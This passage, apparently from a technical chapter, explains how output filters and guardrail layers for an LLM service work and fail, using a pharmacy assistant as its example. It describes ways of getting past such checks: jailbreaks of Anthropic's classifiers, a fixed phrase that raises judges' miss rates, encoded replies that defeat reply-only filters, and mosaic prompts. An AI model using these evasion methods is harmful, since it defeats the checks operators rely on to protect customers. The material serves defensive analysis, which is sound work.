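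Rejecting one output can also change what the model tries next. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, ran an AI agent on 389 tasks with and without a gate that could block its actions. A strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only when it was running. A more lenient gate prevented 29 attacks, and 22 succeeded only when it was running. Operators can't predict such effects by running a filter over old replies, so they have to test the model and gate together.

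### What streaming takes away

Many chat services stream replies, showing each piece of text as the model writes it. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports that, with the company's guardrail service, the first token arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. The streaming measurement used a setting that sends text before checking it, so part of the gain comes from not waiting for the check.

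Guard's streaming mode has no repair step because the layer can't take back what a customer has already read. The mode collects tokens until a sentence is complete, checks the sentence and forwards it. At the first violation, it ends the stream and sends a refusal. A web page could erase the earlier sentences, but the customer may already have read them, and a text message can't be erased.

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) says that operators who check only complete replies must either make customers wait or risk showing them harmful text before withdrawing it. The paper instead proposes a monitor that judges each token as it arrives. The monitor was trained on 29,000 prompts and responses with labels for individual tokens. It ends the reply when the number of tokens judged harmful reaches a threshold, so some of those tokens will already be on the screen.

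Judging a reply before it is complete is difficult. *FreoStream* (2026) points out that a streaming monitor lacks the tokens the model has yet to write. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that single tokens carry too little meaning, so judging them one at a time leads to unstable decisions and frequent false alarms. Its monitor checks each completed sentence while the model continues writing, and releases only the sentences that pass.

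Even a full sentence can be too little text to check before sending it to the customer. Suppose the model writes, "Ibuprofen usually works well for back pain. With warfarin, though, it can cause dangerous bleeding." The first sentence passes any reasonable check. If the connection drops after it is sent, a customer who takes warfarin won't see the warning and could be harmed by following the first sentence.

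If a filter ends the stream or the connection drops, the customer won't receive a notice placed at the end of the reply. The pharmacy should send the notice before any of the model's text, so that every customer who receives part of an answer has already received the notice.

The urgency label is harder to move ahead of the answer, because the model chooses it better after writing the answer. The layer could get the label from a separate call before streaming the answer, but this would add another delay. Since the pharmacy's answers have at most 150 words, it would probably be better to drop streaming, show a "checking your question" message for a few seconds and keep the full loop.

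### How much text to hold back

Operators who do stream can delay the text slightly. Suppose the longest phrase the pharmacy bans has *L* tokens. If the code checks each token before releasing it, it can stop the reply just before a banned phrase is complete, but the customer may have seen all but the last token. To keep the whole phrase off the screen, the code has to hold back the latest *L* − 1 tokens, so that the rest of the phrase is still in the buffer when its final token arrives.

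Here the banned phrase is "double the dose". Counting each word as one token, *L* is 3, so the code holds back two tokens.

| New word | Held back afterwards | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| You | You | (nothing) |
| can | You can | (nothing) |
| double | can double | You |
| the | double the | You can |
| dose | (the code finds the phrase and ends the reply) | You can |

If the reply ends without a match, the code releases the rest of the buffer. At 50 tokens per second, checking for a ten-token phrase delays the text by about a fifth of a second. The code can shorten this delay by holding text back only while it matches the beginning of a banned phrase. It should compare characters instead of tokens, because a model can split the same phrase into tokens in several ways.

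This calculation works for listed phrases but not for rules about meaning, because the last sentence can determine whether an answer is dangerous or safe.

### Two products with opposite defaults

Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails can both check streamed replies. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* and NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* each describe two modes.

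| Product and mode | Order | What the customer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, synchronous (default) | Checks each chunk, then sends it | Only chunks that passed |
| Bedrock, asynchronous | Sends chunks while checking them | Forbidden text, until the check finds it |
| NeMo, `stream_first` on (default) | Sends each chunk, then checks it | A whole forbidden chunk |
| NeMo, `stream_first` off | Checks each chunk, then sends it | Only chunks that passed |

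NeMo's default chunk is 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words of English, so a customer at the pharmacy could receive the entire answer before the first check. A developer can set this up without choosing to. NeMo raises an error if someone tries to stream replies when output checks are configured but streaming is off for those checks. The fix given in the error message is to turn that streaming on, and `stream_first` is on by default unless the developer also changes it.

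Each NeMo check also covers the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so it can detect a phrase that crosses the boundary. But the overlap doesn't delay any text, so even with `stream_first` off, the customer has already received the part of the phrase in the earlier chunk.

Bedrock's asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information such as names. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks, or about nine words. A longer interval means fewer checks and larger pieces of text.

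When NeMo blocks a chunk, it sends a JSON error object and ends the stream. The pharmacy's page has to detect that object and show the fallback. Otherwise, the customer may see the raw JSON or an answer that stops partway.

### Stopping, holding back and inserting

The choice between streaming and waiting also determines which rules the layer can enforce at all. Computer scientists worked out the theory for ordinary programs. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and can only terminate it. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Such a rule has to satisfy three conditions:

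- Each run of the program obeys or breaks the rule by itself, without comparison to other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that follows can put it right.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and terminates the program if it tries to send in the second state. The pharmacy might have a similar rule that no product name may follow the word "emergency", so that customers don't delay going to hospital to buy something. Code can enforce this rule on a stream by tracking whether the word has appeared.

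"No advice appears before the notice" is a safety property, and sending the notice first satisfies it. "Every reply contains the notice" is not a safety property, because a reply that has just begun may still include the notice later, so the code would have no right moment to stop it.

Suppose the pharmacy wants a rule that no dose is shown unless its source follows. When the model writes "400 mg", code that can only stop the stream must decide whether to do so before the next sentence is generated. If it lets the dose through, the dose might appear without a source, but stopping the reply would also block answers that were about to give one.

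Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) proved in *Edit automata* that monitors can enforce more rules if they can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. For the pharmacy, such a monitor would hold back the sentence with the dose and release it when the source arrives. If the reply ended without a source, the monitor would drop the sentence and insert "Ask a pharmacist about the dose".

Ray considers a monitor that can't delay actions because each one takes effect at once and can't be undone, as when an AI agent sends money. Ray's gate allows, blocks or replaces each action before it happens. The gate must be sound, meaning no forbidden sequence of actions occurs, and transparent, meaning it never alters a sequence that obeys the rule. Without the transparency requirement, a gate that blocked everything would satisfy any safety property.

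Ray proves that a gate can be both sound and transparent only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can detect, from the actions so far and the information available to it, whether the next action would break the rule. The proof assumes that this information is correct. Ray's counterexample is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton can delay the payment until the confirmation comes, but the gate must decide on the payment immediately, and blocking it would alter a sequence that might have complied. Allowing the gate to replace actions doesn't extend the set of rules it can enforce.

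A word shown on a customer's screen, like a payment, can't be taken back. Code that forwards each token immediately can therefore enforce only what Ray's gate can, while a layer that holds the whole reply before sending it can do what an edit automaton can.

| Rule about replies | Forwarding each token at once | Holding the whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| No product name follows "emergency" | Yes | Yes |
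| No advice appears before the notice | Yes | Yes |
| No dose is shown unless its source follows | Only by blocking every dose | Yes |
| The answer would be the same whatever the customer's medical record contained | No | No |

The rule about sources works only if code can recognise a dose and a source, for instance because the schema gives each its own field. It also requires only that a source be present, so the model could cite a leaflet that does not support the dose.

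Holding text back doesn't help with the last rule because that rule also depends on replies the model never wrote. A greeting of "Hello" reveals nothing by itself, but if the model wrote "Good morning" to everyone whose record mentioned a pregnancy, "Hello" would reveal that the customer's record didn't mention one. Schneider shows that rules about the flow of information generally have this form, and that monitors said to enforce them actually enforce something stricter. The pharmacy can also enforce a stricter rule by never giving the model the record.

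Enforcing a deadline depends more on inserting text than on holding it back. No one can observe a violation of "every customer eventually gets a reply" in a finite time, but they can if the rule requires a reply within ten seconds. Code that can only block output still can't enforce that deadline, because blocking output produces no reply. The layer can enforce it by sending the fallback after nine seconds, however many retries remain.

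## How output filters decide and how often they err

The proxy layer can enforce more rules if it holds back each reply until it is complete, but only rules whose violations code can recognise. Comparing strings can't identify dangerous advice, so the pharmacy needs an output filter.

### Phrase rules, classifiers and judges

The filter that needs the least computation is a list of forbidden phrases or character patterns. It checks the reply for a match, usually in well under a millisecond. It detects the listed text exactly, but that text is only a rough sign of the meaning the operator wants to block. For example, a ban on "double the dose" also blocks the warning "Never double the dose".

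A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. It takes the reply, often together with the customer's question, and returns a score, typically between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold, and code blocks every reply that scores at or above it. Many current classifiers, called guard models, are small language models retrained for this task. *TRACE* (2026) lists about 14,000 training examples for Meta's first Llama Guard in 2023 and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard in 2026. A guard model typically adds tens or hundreds of milliseconds of delay. It tends to err on text unlike its training examples, and it may react to wording more than to meaning. *Omni-UBench* (2026), which tested guards on text, pictures and video, found them over-sensitive to superficial cues in language.

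A judge is a language model that receives the reply along with a written policy, such as "Block any reply that recommends more than the maximum dose". It returns a verdict and sometimes a reason. The operator can change the rule by editing the policy, without retraining anything, but has to write it well because judges misapply vague policies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model built for this purpose, comes with no default policy, so *AprielGuard* (2025) had to write one before testing it. A large judge can cost as much to run as the model it checks, and the text under review can contain wording that sways its verdict.

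Here is how the three might treat four replies, with invented scores and a threshold of 0.5:

| Reply | Phrase rule: "double the dose" | Classifier | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can double the dose." | Blocks | 0.97, blocks | Blocks |
| "Never double the dose." | Blocks (false block) | 0.30, passes | Passes |
| "If it still hurts, take two lots at once." | Passes (miss) | 0.62, blocks | Blocks |
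| "Ibuprofen is fine for your back", to the customer on warfarin | Passes (miss) | 0.04, passes (miss) | Blocks only if it also receives a question that mentions warfarin |

The third row is the case for filtering, because neither a template nor a schema can reject an answer because of what its free text means. Filters can also catch harms that nobody listed in advance. If the model told a customer to hide her tablets from her doctor, a phrase list would probably miss it, but a judge with a policy against endangering customers could block it. The gateway described in *Innovative Guardrails for Generative AI* cut toxic output by 75% on benchmarks, with a moderate delay.

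### What the customer receives after a block

A filter only decides whether a reply may pass. If it blocks the reply, code usually discards the model's text and sends fixed text instead. At the pharmacy, this would be the same fallback customers get after repeated format errors. The operator can guarantee the exact wording of that fallback, but not that the filter will trigger it at the right times.

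Some services replace a blocked reply with another model's answer. When classifiers stop Claude Fable 5 from answering, Anthropic passes the request to a less capable model and tells the user. This keeps the service useful, but the replacement is also unconstrained text.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the pharmacy's classifier checks a million replies, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are forbidden. At a threshold of 0.5, it detects 95% of the forbidden replies and blocks 1% of the permitted ones, so it catches 950, misses 50 and wrongly blocks 9,990. Only about 9% of the replies it blocks are forbidden, because permitted replies are so much more common. The other rows show invented results for a higher and a lower threshold.

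| Threshold | Forbidden replies caught | Forbidden replies missed | Permitted replies blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 990 | 10 | 119,880 | 0.8% |

If *b* is the share of replies that are forbidden, *d* the share of those that the filter detects and *f* its false-block rate, then

$$\text{share of blocks that are right} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

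The filter is still worth having at a threshold of 0.5. About one in 20,000 of the replies that reach customers is forbidden, compared with one in 1,000 without the filter. Whether to lower the threshold further depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 stops another 150 forbidden replies and adds about 60 false blocks for each one. Lowering it again to 0.1 stops only 40 more and adds about 2,700 false blocks for each.

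Published figures for precision, the share of blocks that are correct, can mislead operators because benchmarks contain far more forbidden text than ordinary traffic. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that a small guard that screens users' requests detects 90.5% of harmful ones, wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless ones and has a precision of 91.8%. Those figures imply that roughly a third of the benchmark was harmful. If only 0.1% of requests were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 2%.

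An operator can improve precision by sending the replies that one filter flags to a second, more careful filter. In the example, the first filter would flag 10,940 replies. If the second had the same error rates and made its errors independently, it would confirm 902 of the 950 forbidden replies and block only 100 permitted ones. About 90% of the final blocks would then be right, though the number of missed forbidden replies would rise from 50 to 98. Real filters often make the same mistakes as each other, so the gain would be smaller.

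Operators can't always make such a table for a filter they rent. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) points out that some commercial services return no probability scores, so operators can't calculate some standard performance measures.

### The best possible trade-off

Ray proves that when the information available to a filter is fixed, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate. The curve through these points is the error frontier. Adding rules, taking a vote among several judges or putting a wrapper around the filter cannot improve on this frontier if they use the same information.

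The proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. The best rule ranks each kind of evidence by how much more common it is among forbidden replies than among permitted ones, then blocks from the top of the list down. Suppose a filter can tell only three kinds of reply apart:

| What the filter can detect | Share of forbidden replies | Share of permitted replies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
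| A dose above the usual maximum | 70% | 1% | 70 |
| A dose within the usual range | 25% | 19% | 1.3 |
| No dose | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

A filter that blocks only the top row misses 30% of forbidden replies and blocks 1% of permitted ones. If it also blocks the middle row, it misses 5% and blocks 20%. If it blocks the top row and a random half of the middle row, it misses 17.5% and blocks 10.5%. A committee of ten judges with the same information would still have to decide how often to block each row, so it could not beat these combinations of error rates.

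Giving a filter more information can move the frontier. A dose within the usual range may be dangerous for a customer with kidney disease, so a filter that received the customer's medical history could divide the middle row and treat the parts differently. Ray tested judges on 123 pairs of actions proposed by an AI agent. The two actions in each pair were identical, but one followed an instruction from the user and the other followed an instruction from untrusted material. A judge that receives only the actions has to guess which was unauthorised. When the source of the instruction was included, a judge with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised action as riskier 97% of the time, counting ties as half. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so 56% of the time, and one with half a billion stayed at 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

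The theorem doesn't establish how close existing filters are to the frontier, and combining two imperfect filters may still produce a better one. The theorem also assumes that blocking doesn't change what the model proposes next, but the retry experiments showed that it sometimes does.

### Twenty-three judges on the same items

Ray also had 23 judges, including open models, closed models and dedicated guards, score 132 short instructions from a benchmark for AI agents. Of these, 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. The measure was AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random violation above a random permitted item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models were not consistently better. With so few items, the test could not show that any judge was better than Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from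 Google that scored 0.813.

A ranking doesn't determine where the operator should set the threshold, so Ray used a procedure that guarantees a maximum average miss rate, provided future violations resemble the known ones. With a target of 5%, it made every judge block everything because the sample was too small. Short of blocking everything, the procedure can set the threshold no lower than the lowest score among the known violations, and a new violation has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of scoring below all *n* known ones. Ray calibrated on half the items at a time, which left at most 18 violations. Since 1/19 is 5.3%, even a perfect judge would have had to block everything. The pharmacy would need at least 19 examples of dangerous replies to aim for 5%, and 999 to aim for 0.1%.

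At a 10% target, which is more informative about the judges, Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted items. Llama Guard 3, which has a fixed operating point, missed 46% of violations and wrongly blocked 10% of permitted items. On another set of agent actions, it missed only 15% and wrongly blocked 9%. The benchmark is hard partly because the judges lacked context, without which some of the attackers' goals look innocent.

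High false-block rates can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Ray ran an agent through 949 tasks with and without a strict judge. The judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In one group of 560 tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without the judge, the judge still blocked 85% of the actions.

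### Calibration under attack

A threshold calibrated on ordinary violations may not hold when someone is trying to evade it. Ray added one fixed 16-token phrase to the text of all 35 violations, without changing what they asked for, and kept the threshold the same. Misses rose detectably for 8 of the 11 judges, by between 20 and 60 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B went from missing 23% to 80%. Two Claude 4.5 models missed fewer violations, although that change could be chance. This test used only one phrase, and a determined attacker might do better. Ray ran a secondary test on violations that one of those two models, Claude Opus 4.5, had already flagged. Using the best of several phrases raised misses by 28 percentage points.

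Under Ray's theorem, the guaranteed limit on the miss rate rises by the attacker's advantage, which is the most an attacker can raise that rate. If the operator calibrated for at most 5% misses on a single decision and the attacker's advantage is 20 percentage points, the guarantee weakens to 25%. The operator could restore the 5% guarantee by calibrating more strictly, but only if the attacker's advantage has a proven upper limit below 5 percentage points. Tests of particular attacks can't establish that limit, because they measure only the harm those attacks do.

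### Tests of open guard models

Operators who run their own filter can choose from many free guard models. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compared five of them on a robustness test of model outputs. The paper introduces a competing guard, so its choice of tests may not favour these five.

| Guard | False blocks | Misses | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18% | 51% | 21 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 66% | 63 ms |
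| Llama Guard 4 12B | 5% | 69% | 86 ms |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1% | 33% | 97 ms |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | under 1% | 42% | 243 ms |

Llama Guard 4 is newer and larger than Llama Guard 3 8B but did worse on both measures. The fastest guard, Llama Guard 3 1B, had quite different results on another test. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) used it to screen medical questions, and it blocked more than 98% of the harmful ones and 6.4% of the harmless ones. Google's ShieldGemma 2B blocked a similar share of the harmful questions but only 1.3% of the harmless ones. Results in *Omni-UBench* also varied with the test. Guards caught on average 89% of the harmful items in the HarmBench collection and 39% of those in SIUO, and one guard caught 94% in HarmBench and 8% in SIUO. A pharmacy can learn little from a guard's average score, so it should test the guard on its own customers' questions.

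Even a filter with a good detection rate may mostly catch requests that the model would have refused anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests and wrote each in three versions with the same aim, from indirect to blunt. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones, where a request counted as answered if the model complied in any of eight attempts. Four guards screened the same requests, each set to flag 1% of harmless ones. The first two columns of results cover the indirect versions, and the last covers the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer version.

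| Guard | Caught among requests the model refused | Caught among requests the model answered | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 63% | 55% | 153 |

The guards and the model both treated explicit wording as a sign of harm, so they tended to fail on the same requests. Combining filters therefore helped little. Karne combined these four guards with three monitors that read the model's internal state, and held the whole set to a 1% false-flag rate. The combined set missed 184 of the 344, while the best guard alone missed 153.

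Better training data helped much more. After Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at every level of explicitness, it caught 89% of the requests the model answered, up from 24%, and also improved on benchmarks outside its training data. All these guards read only the request. A filter that reads the reply has more evidence, because the reply contains the harmful detail, but Karne did not test one.

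### Anthropic's classifiers

The most detailed public record of a deployed filter comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described one classifier for requests and another that checked replies as the model wrote them. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content, used it to generate artificial examples, and trained the classifiers on those. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Outsiders invited to break the system found one universal jailbreak, a method of attack that works on most questions in a field.

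Further testing found attacks that hid the meaning of a reply from any classifier that read it without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the request classifier with one that reads the request and the reply together. This moved the system to a better frontier, in Ray's terms, but cost 50% more to run. To save money, the new system first runs a cheaper classifier that forwards only suspicious conversations, about a tenth of the total.

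In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the model computes while it reads and writes. For one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. The system sends conversations that the probe flags to a classifier and combines the two scores. The combination outperformed either one alone. The probe seems to make different mistakes from the classifier, which brings the pair closer to the frontier, but it adds no new information about the text because the model computes those numbers from the same text. A pharmacy that calls another company's model can't build a probe because it can't access the model's internal numbers.

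| System | Computing cost relative to the first row | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious bypass obtains answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons of mass destruction, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The drop in computation is beyond doubt, but the last improvement in robustness may be due to chance. Testers found one serious bypass of the final system in about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours. At the first row's rate, they would have expected 3.7, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. Specialists outside the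 bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

In a month-long trial on live traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of requests, or 500 in a million. Even if every flag had been wrong, that would be about a twentieth of the false blocks in the pharmacy example. The rate is low partly because hardly any ordinary conversation comes close to the filter's subject, weapons of mass destruction. The pharmacy's filter has a harder task because a dangerous dose and a safe one may differ by a single digit.

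Anthropic faced that difficulty when it extended its classifiers to cybersecurity and most of biology for Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", meaning that the classifiers were set to block many requests that were probably harmless. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but those sessions were concentrated in a few subjects. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered them on the day after launch. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes a test by the company Vals AI that counted refusals as failures. Fable 5's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%. A pharmacy's questions would have been among the most likely to be blocked.

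Participants in an external bounty programme found no universal jailbreak of the classifiers in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Amazon researchers then found a technique that got past the classifiers and led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic judged the exposed behaviour low-risk, but trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also produced more false blocks during routine coding.

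Later updates reduced false blocks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, mostly on everyday questions about topics such as symptoms and lab results. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that Fable 5.1 had 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because Anthropic had decided to let users search for vulnerabilities. That part of the gain came from a change in the rule rather than more accurate filtering. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 then had about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but block counts can't confirm this because they leave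 out the requests the filter missed.

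## Which rules an output check can enforce exactly

Better training data and more information about the case can make a filter err less often. A short program can check some rules without ever making a mistake, such as a requirement to include the pharmacy's notice, but no program could check certain other rules correctly every time.

### When an exact check exists

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that if a model can produce every finite string of characters, an exact check exists for a rule if and only if the rule is decidable. A rule here is a set of forbidden texts, and a check is a program that receives a prompt and a reply, always finishes, and either passes or blocks the reply. A rule is decidable if some program can take any text and, after a finite time, correctly report whether it is forbidden.

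Half of the proof is immediate. If a program decides the rule, that program can serve as the check.

For the other half, suppose we have an exact check and want to know whether a particular text is forbidden. The check also needs a prompt, so we run the model on one combination of prompt and random draws after another until it produces the text. This search always succeeds because the model can produce every text. We then give the prompt and the text to the check, which blocks the text only if it is forbidden. Together, the search and the check form a program that decides the rule.

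This argument applies however the check works, so a very large model used as a judge has the same limit as a list of phrases. Randomness doesn't remove the limit, because if a rule is undecidable, every randomized check gets some reply wrong at least half the time.

### Why an undecidable rule means infinitely many errors

The halting problem is the standard example of an undecidable question. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it finishes or runs forever.

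Suppose a rule forbids replies that contain a program which would ever delete a file. For any program P that deletes nothing, we can write a new program that runs P and then deletes a file. The new program breaks the rule exactly when P finishes. An exact check would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Amer and colleagues adapt a 1953 theorem by Henry Rice to prove that no exact check exists for any rule that judges programs purely by the actions they perform, unless the rule forbids all programs or none.

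A check for an undecidable rule must also give the wrong verdict on infinitely many texts. If it erred on only finitely many, a programmer could list those texts and reverse the verdict on each. The check would then be exact, which is impossible for an undecidable rule.

The operator can still choose whether the check wrongly blocks permitted replies or wrongly passes forbidden ones, but eliminating either kind of error leaves infinitely many cases of the other. Amer and colleagues warn against treating false blocks as harmless, because a blocked reply may contain a warning or a remedy that somebody needed. The phrase rule, for example, blocked the warning "Never double the dose".

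### The pharmacy's rules

| Rule for every reply | Can a program decide it? |
|---|---|
| Contains the notice | Yes |
| Matches the schema | Yes |
| Contains no banned phrase | Yes |
| Says nothing false | No, for statements of arithmetic; for medical advice, the rule is too vague to have an answer |
| Contains no program that does harm | No, if harm means certain actions at any time in the future |
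| Does not undermine the notice | The rule is too vague to have an answer |

Code can decide the first three by comparing characters and parsing the reply. A finite automaton can check for banned phrases in one step per character, and it can take some context into account, for instance by forbidding "ibuprofen" unless the next word is "gel".

Whether an output check can exactly enforce the rule "says nothing false" depends on the kind of statement being checked. Amer and colleagues consider statements about whole numbers that use addition, multiplication and words such as "every" and "some". It follows from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that no program can block every false statement of this kind and allow every true one. If the statements use addition but not multiplication, a program can decide whether each one is true.

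This result has little bearing on a pharmacy's assistant, because customers rarely ask it about number theory. For medical statements, nobody has said exactly which texts the rule forbids. "Ibuprofen usually works well for back pain" may be true of one group of patients and false of another, and experts may disagree about what counts as "usually". Until someone settles such points, the rule is not precise enough to be either decidable or undecidable.

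The pharmacy could replace part of it with a precise rule. For example, if the schema has separate fields for the medicine and the dose, code can check exactly whether the dose exceeds the maximum listed for that medicine in a table. If the table is out of date, the code will enforce the wrong limit.

The rule against harmful programs is undecidable when it covers anything a program might ever do, but a time limit makes it decidable. If the rule forbids only programs that delete a file within their first million steps, the check can run the program in isolation for a million steps and see whether it deletes one.

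The theorem closest to the rule "does not undermine the notice" shows that no program can decide which messages would lead an imaginary reader to do something harmful. This reader perfectly carries out any program that a message describes, with unlimited time and memory. Customers are nothing like this reader, and Amer and colleagues say the result "is not a theorem about persuasion".

So nobody has proved the pharmacy's rule undecidable. The rule is vague, because two pharmacists could disagree about whether "You won't need to ask anyone else" undermines the notice. The operator could make it precise by defining a reply as undermining the notice whenever a particular judge model, with fixed settings and no randomness, scores it above 0.5. That rule is decidable, and the judge is an exact check for it by definition. But the judge's scores may still differ from what the operator meant, and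 decidability theorems don't measure that difference.

### How the theorem applies to real services

Every real service limits the length of a reply, so its model can produce only finitely many replies. Amer and colleagues point out that an exact check therefore exists for any rule, even an undecidable one. A program could in principle look up each reply in a list of the forbidden ones.

Someone would have to write the list, though, and with a vocabulary of 20,000 words there are about $10^{645}$ sequences of 150 words. The pharmacist who approved 61 prewritten texts had a list short enough to read. For an undecidable rule, no single algorithm can produce the right check for every length limit, but the paper does not rule out that a particular limit might allow a check that takes little computation. For a deployed assistant, then, the theorem mainly rules out a general method for building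 perfect checks.

The theorem also doesn't depend on how often each text occurs, so it sets no minimum for a filter's average error. Amer and colleagues show that for any rule and any fixed pattern of traffic, some check never misses a violation and has a false-block rate as low as you like. The check uses a finite set of replies that covers, say, 99.9% of traffic. It passes the permitted replies in that set and blocks everything else, so it wrongly blocks at most 0.1% of replies. Someone has to classify the whole set correctly, and the set would be enormous because free text rarely repeats word for word. Since errors are unavoidable for some rules but can be rare, Amer and colleagues recommend writing such rules as a tolerated error rate for a specified use and adversary.

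The adversary has to be part of the statement because a low average doesn't limit the damage an attacker can do. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of requests come from attackers, each attempt gets a forbidden reply past the check with probability $\sigma$, and each such reply costs at least $\lambda$. Then

$$\text{expected loss per request} \ge \alpha \, \sigma \, \lambda$$

If one request in 1,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed and each success costs £10,000, the pharmacy loses at least £5 per request on average, however rarely the filter errs with ordinary customers.

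NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* reports that Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, applies Gödel's reasoning to AI. His proof, according to NIST, shows that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every prompt from attackers who keep adapting. NIST concludes that organisations have to keep monitoring and updating their defences. A check for the notice doesn't need such updates, because its result depends only on the characters in the reply.

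A check can also enforce a rule exactly when the rule forbids an action instead of a text. Suppose the assistant could place orders, and the pharmacy forbade any order of more than two packs. Code that sees every order before it goes out, and can stop it, enforces this rule exactly without predicting anything from the model's text. The operator has to list the forbidden actions, and the code has to be able to see and stop every one. This doesn't work if the forbidden action is showing the customer a text with a certain meaning, because the code would then have to judge the text.

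### Encoded replies

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, looked for an impossibility result that holds even when replies have limited length. They assume that encoding a forbidden text, such as encrypting instructions for tax fraud, doesn't make it acceptable if the reader knows how to decode it.

For any forbidden text and any permitted text, some code turns the first into the second. If the model will apply any code a user describes, and the filter doesn't know which codes the user knows, any reply could be an encoded forbidden text. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that a filter which reads only the reply must therefore permit every possible reply or none.

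This is consistent with the claim that an exact check exists for replies of limited length. Amer and colleagues assume a fixed set of forbidden texts, while in this argument the set depends on what the reader can decode.

The argument needs three conditions, and deployed systems meet them only in part:

- The model must apply the user's code correctly. Glukhov and colleagues noted that models in 2023 often made mistakes, but that a tool for running programs could remove this obstacle.
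- The filter must read only the reply. One that also reads the request may notice the instructions for encoding. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover filters of this kind, which include Anthropic's later classifiers.
- The user must have a suitable code. Someone who builds a code in which "Ask at the counter" stands for a forbidden text must already have that text. An ordinary cipher avoids this problem, but usually produces gibberish, which the pharmacy could block for not looking like English.

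The pharmacy could counter this kind of attack by refusing requests for encoded text. Recognising those requests would require another judgement about meaning, but customers seldom need encoded advice.

### Permitted parts of a forbidden whole

Glukhov and colleagues also describe mosaic prompts, in which a user collects harmless pieces of information in separate conversations and puts them together afterwards. Suppose the pharmacy forbids any reply that contains another customer's full address. Someone could ask for the street in one conversation, the house number in a second and the town in a third. A check could apply the rule correctly to every reply and still fail to protect the address.

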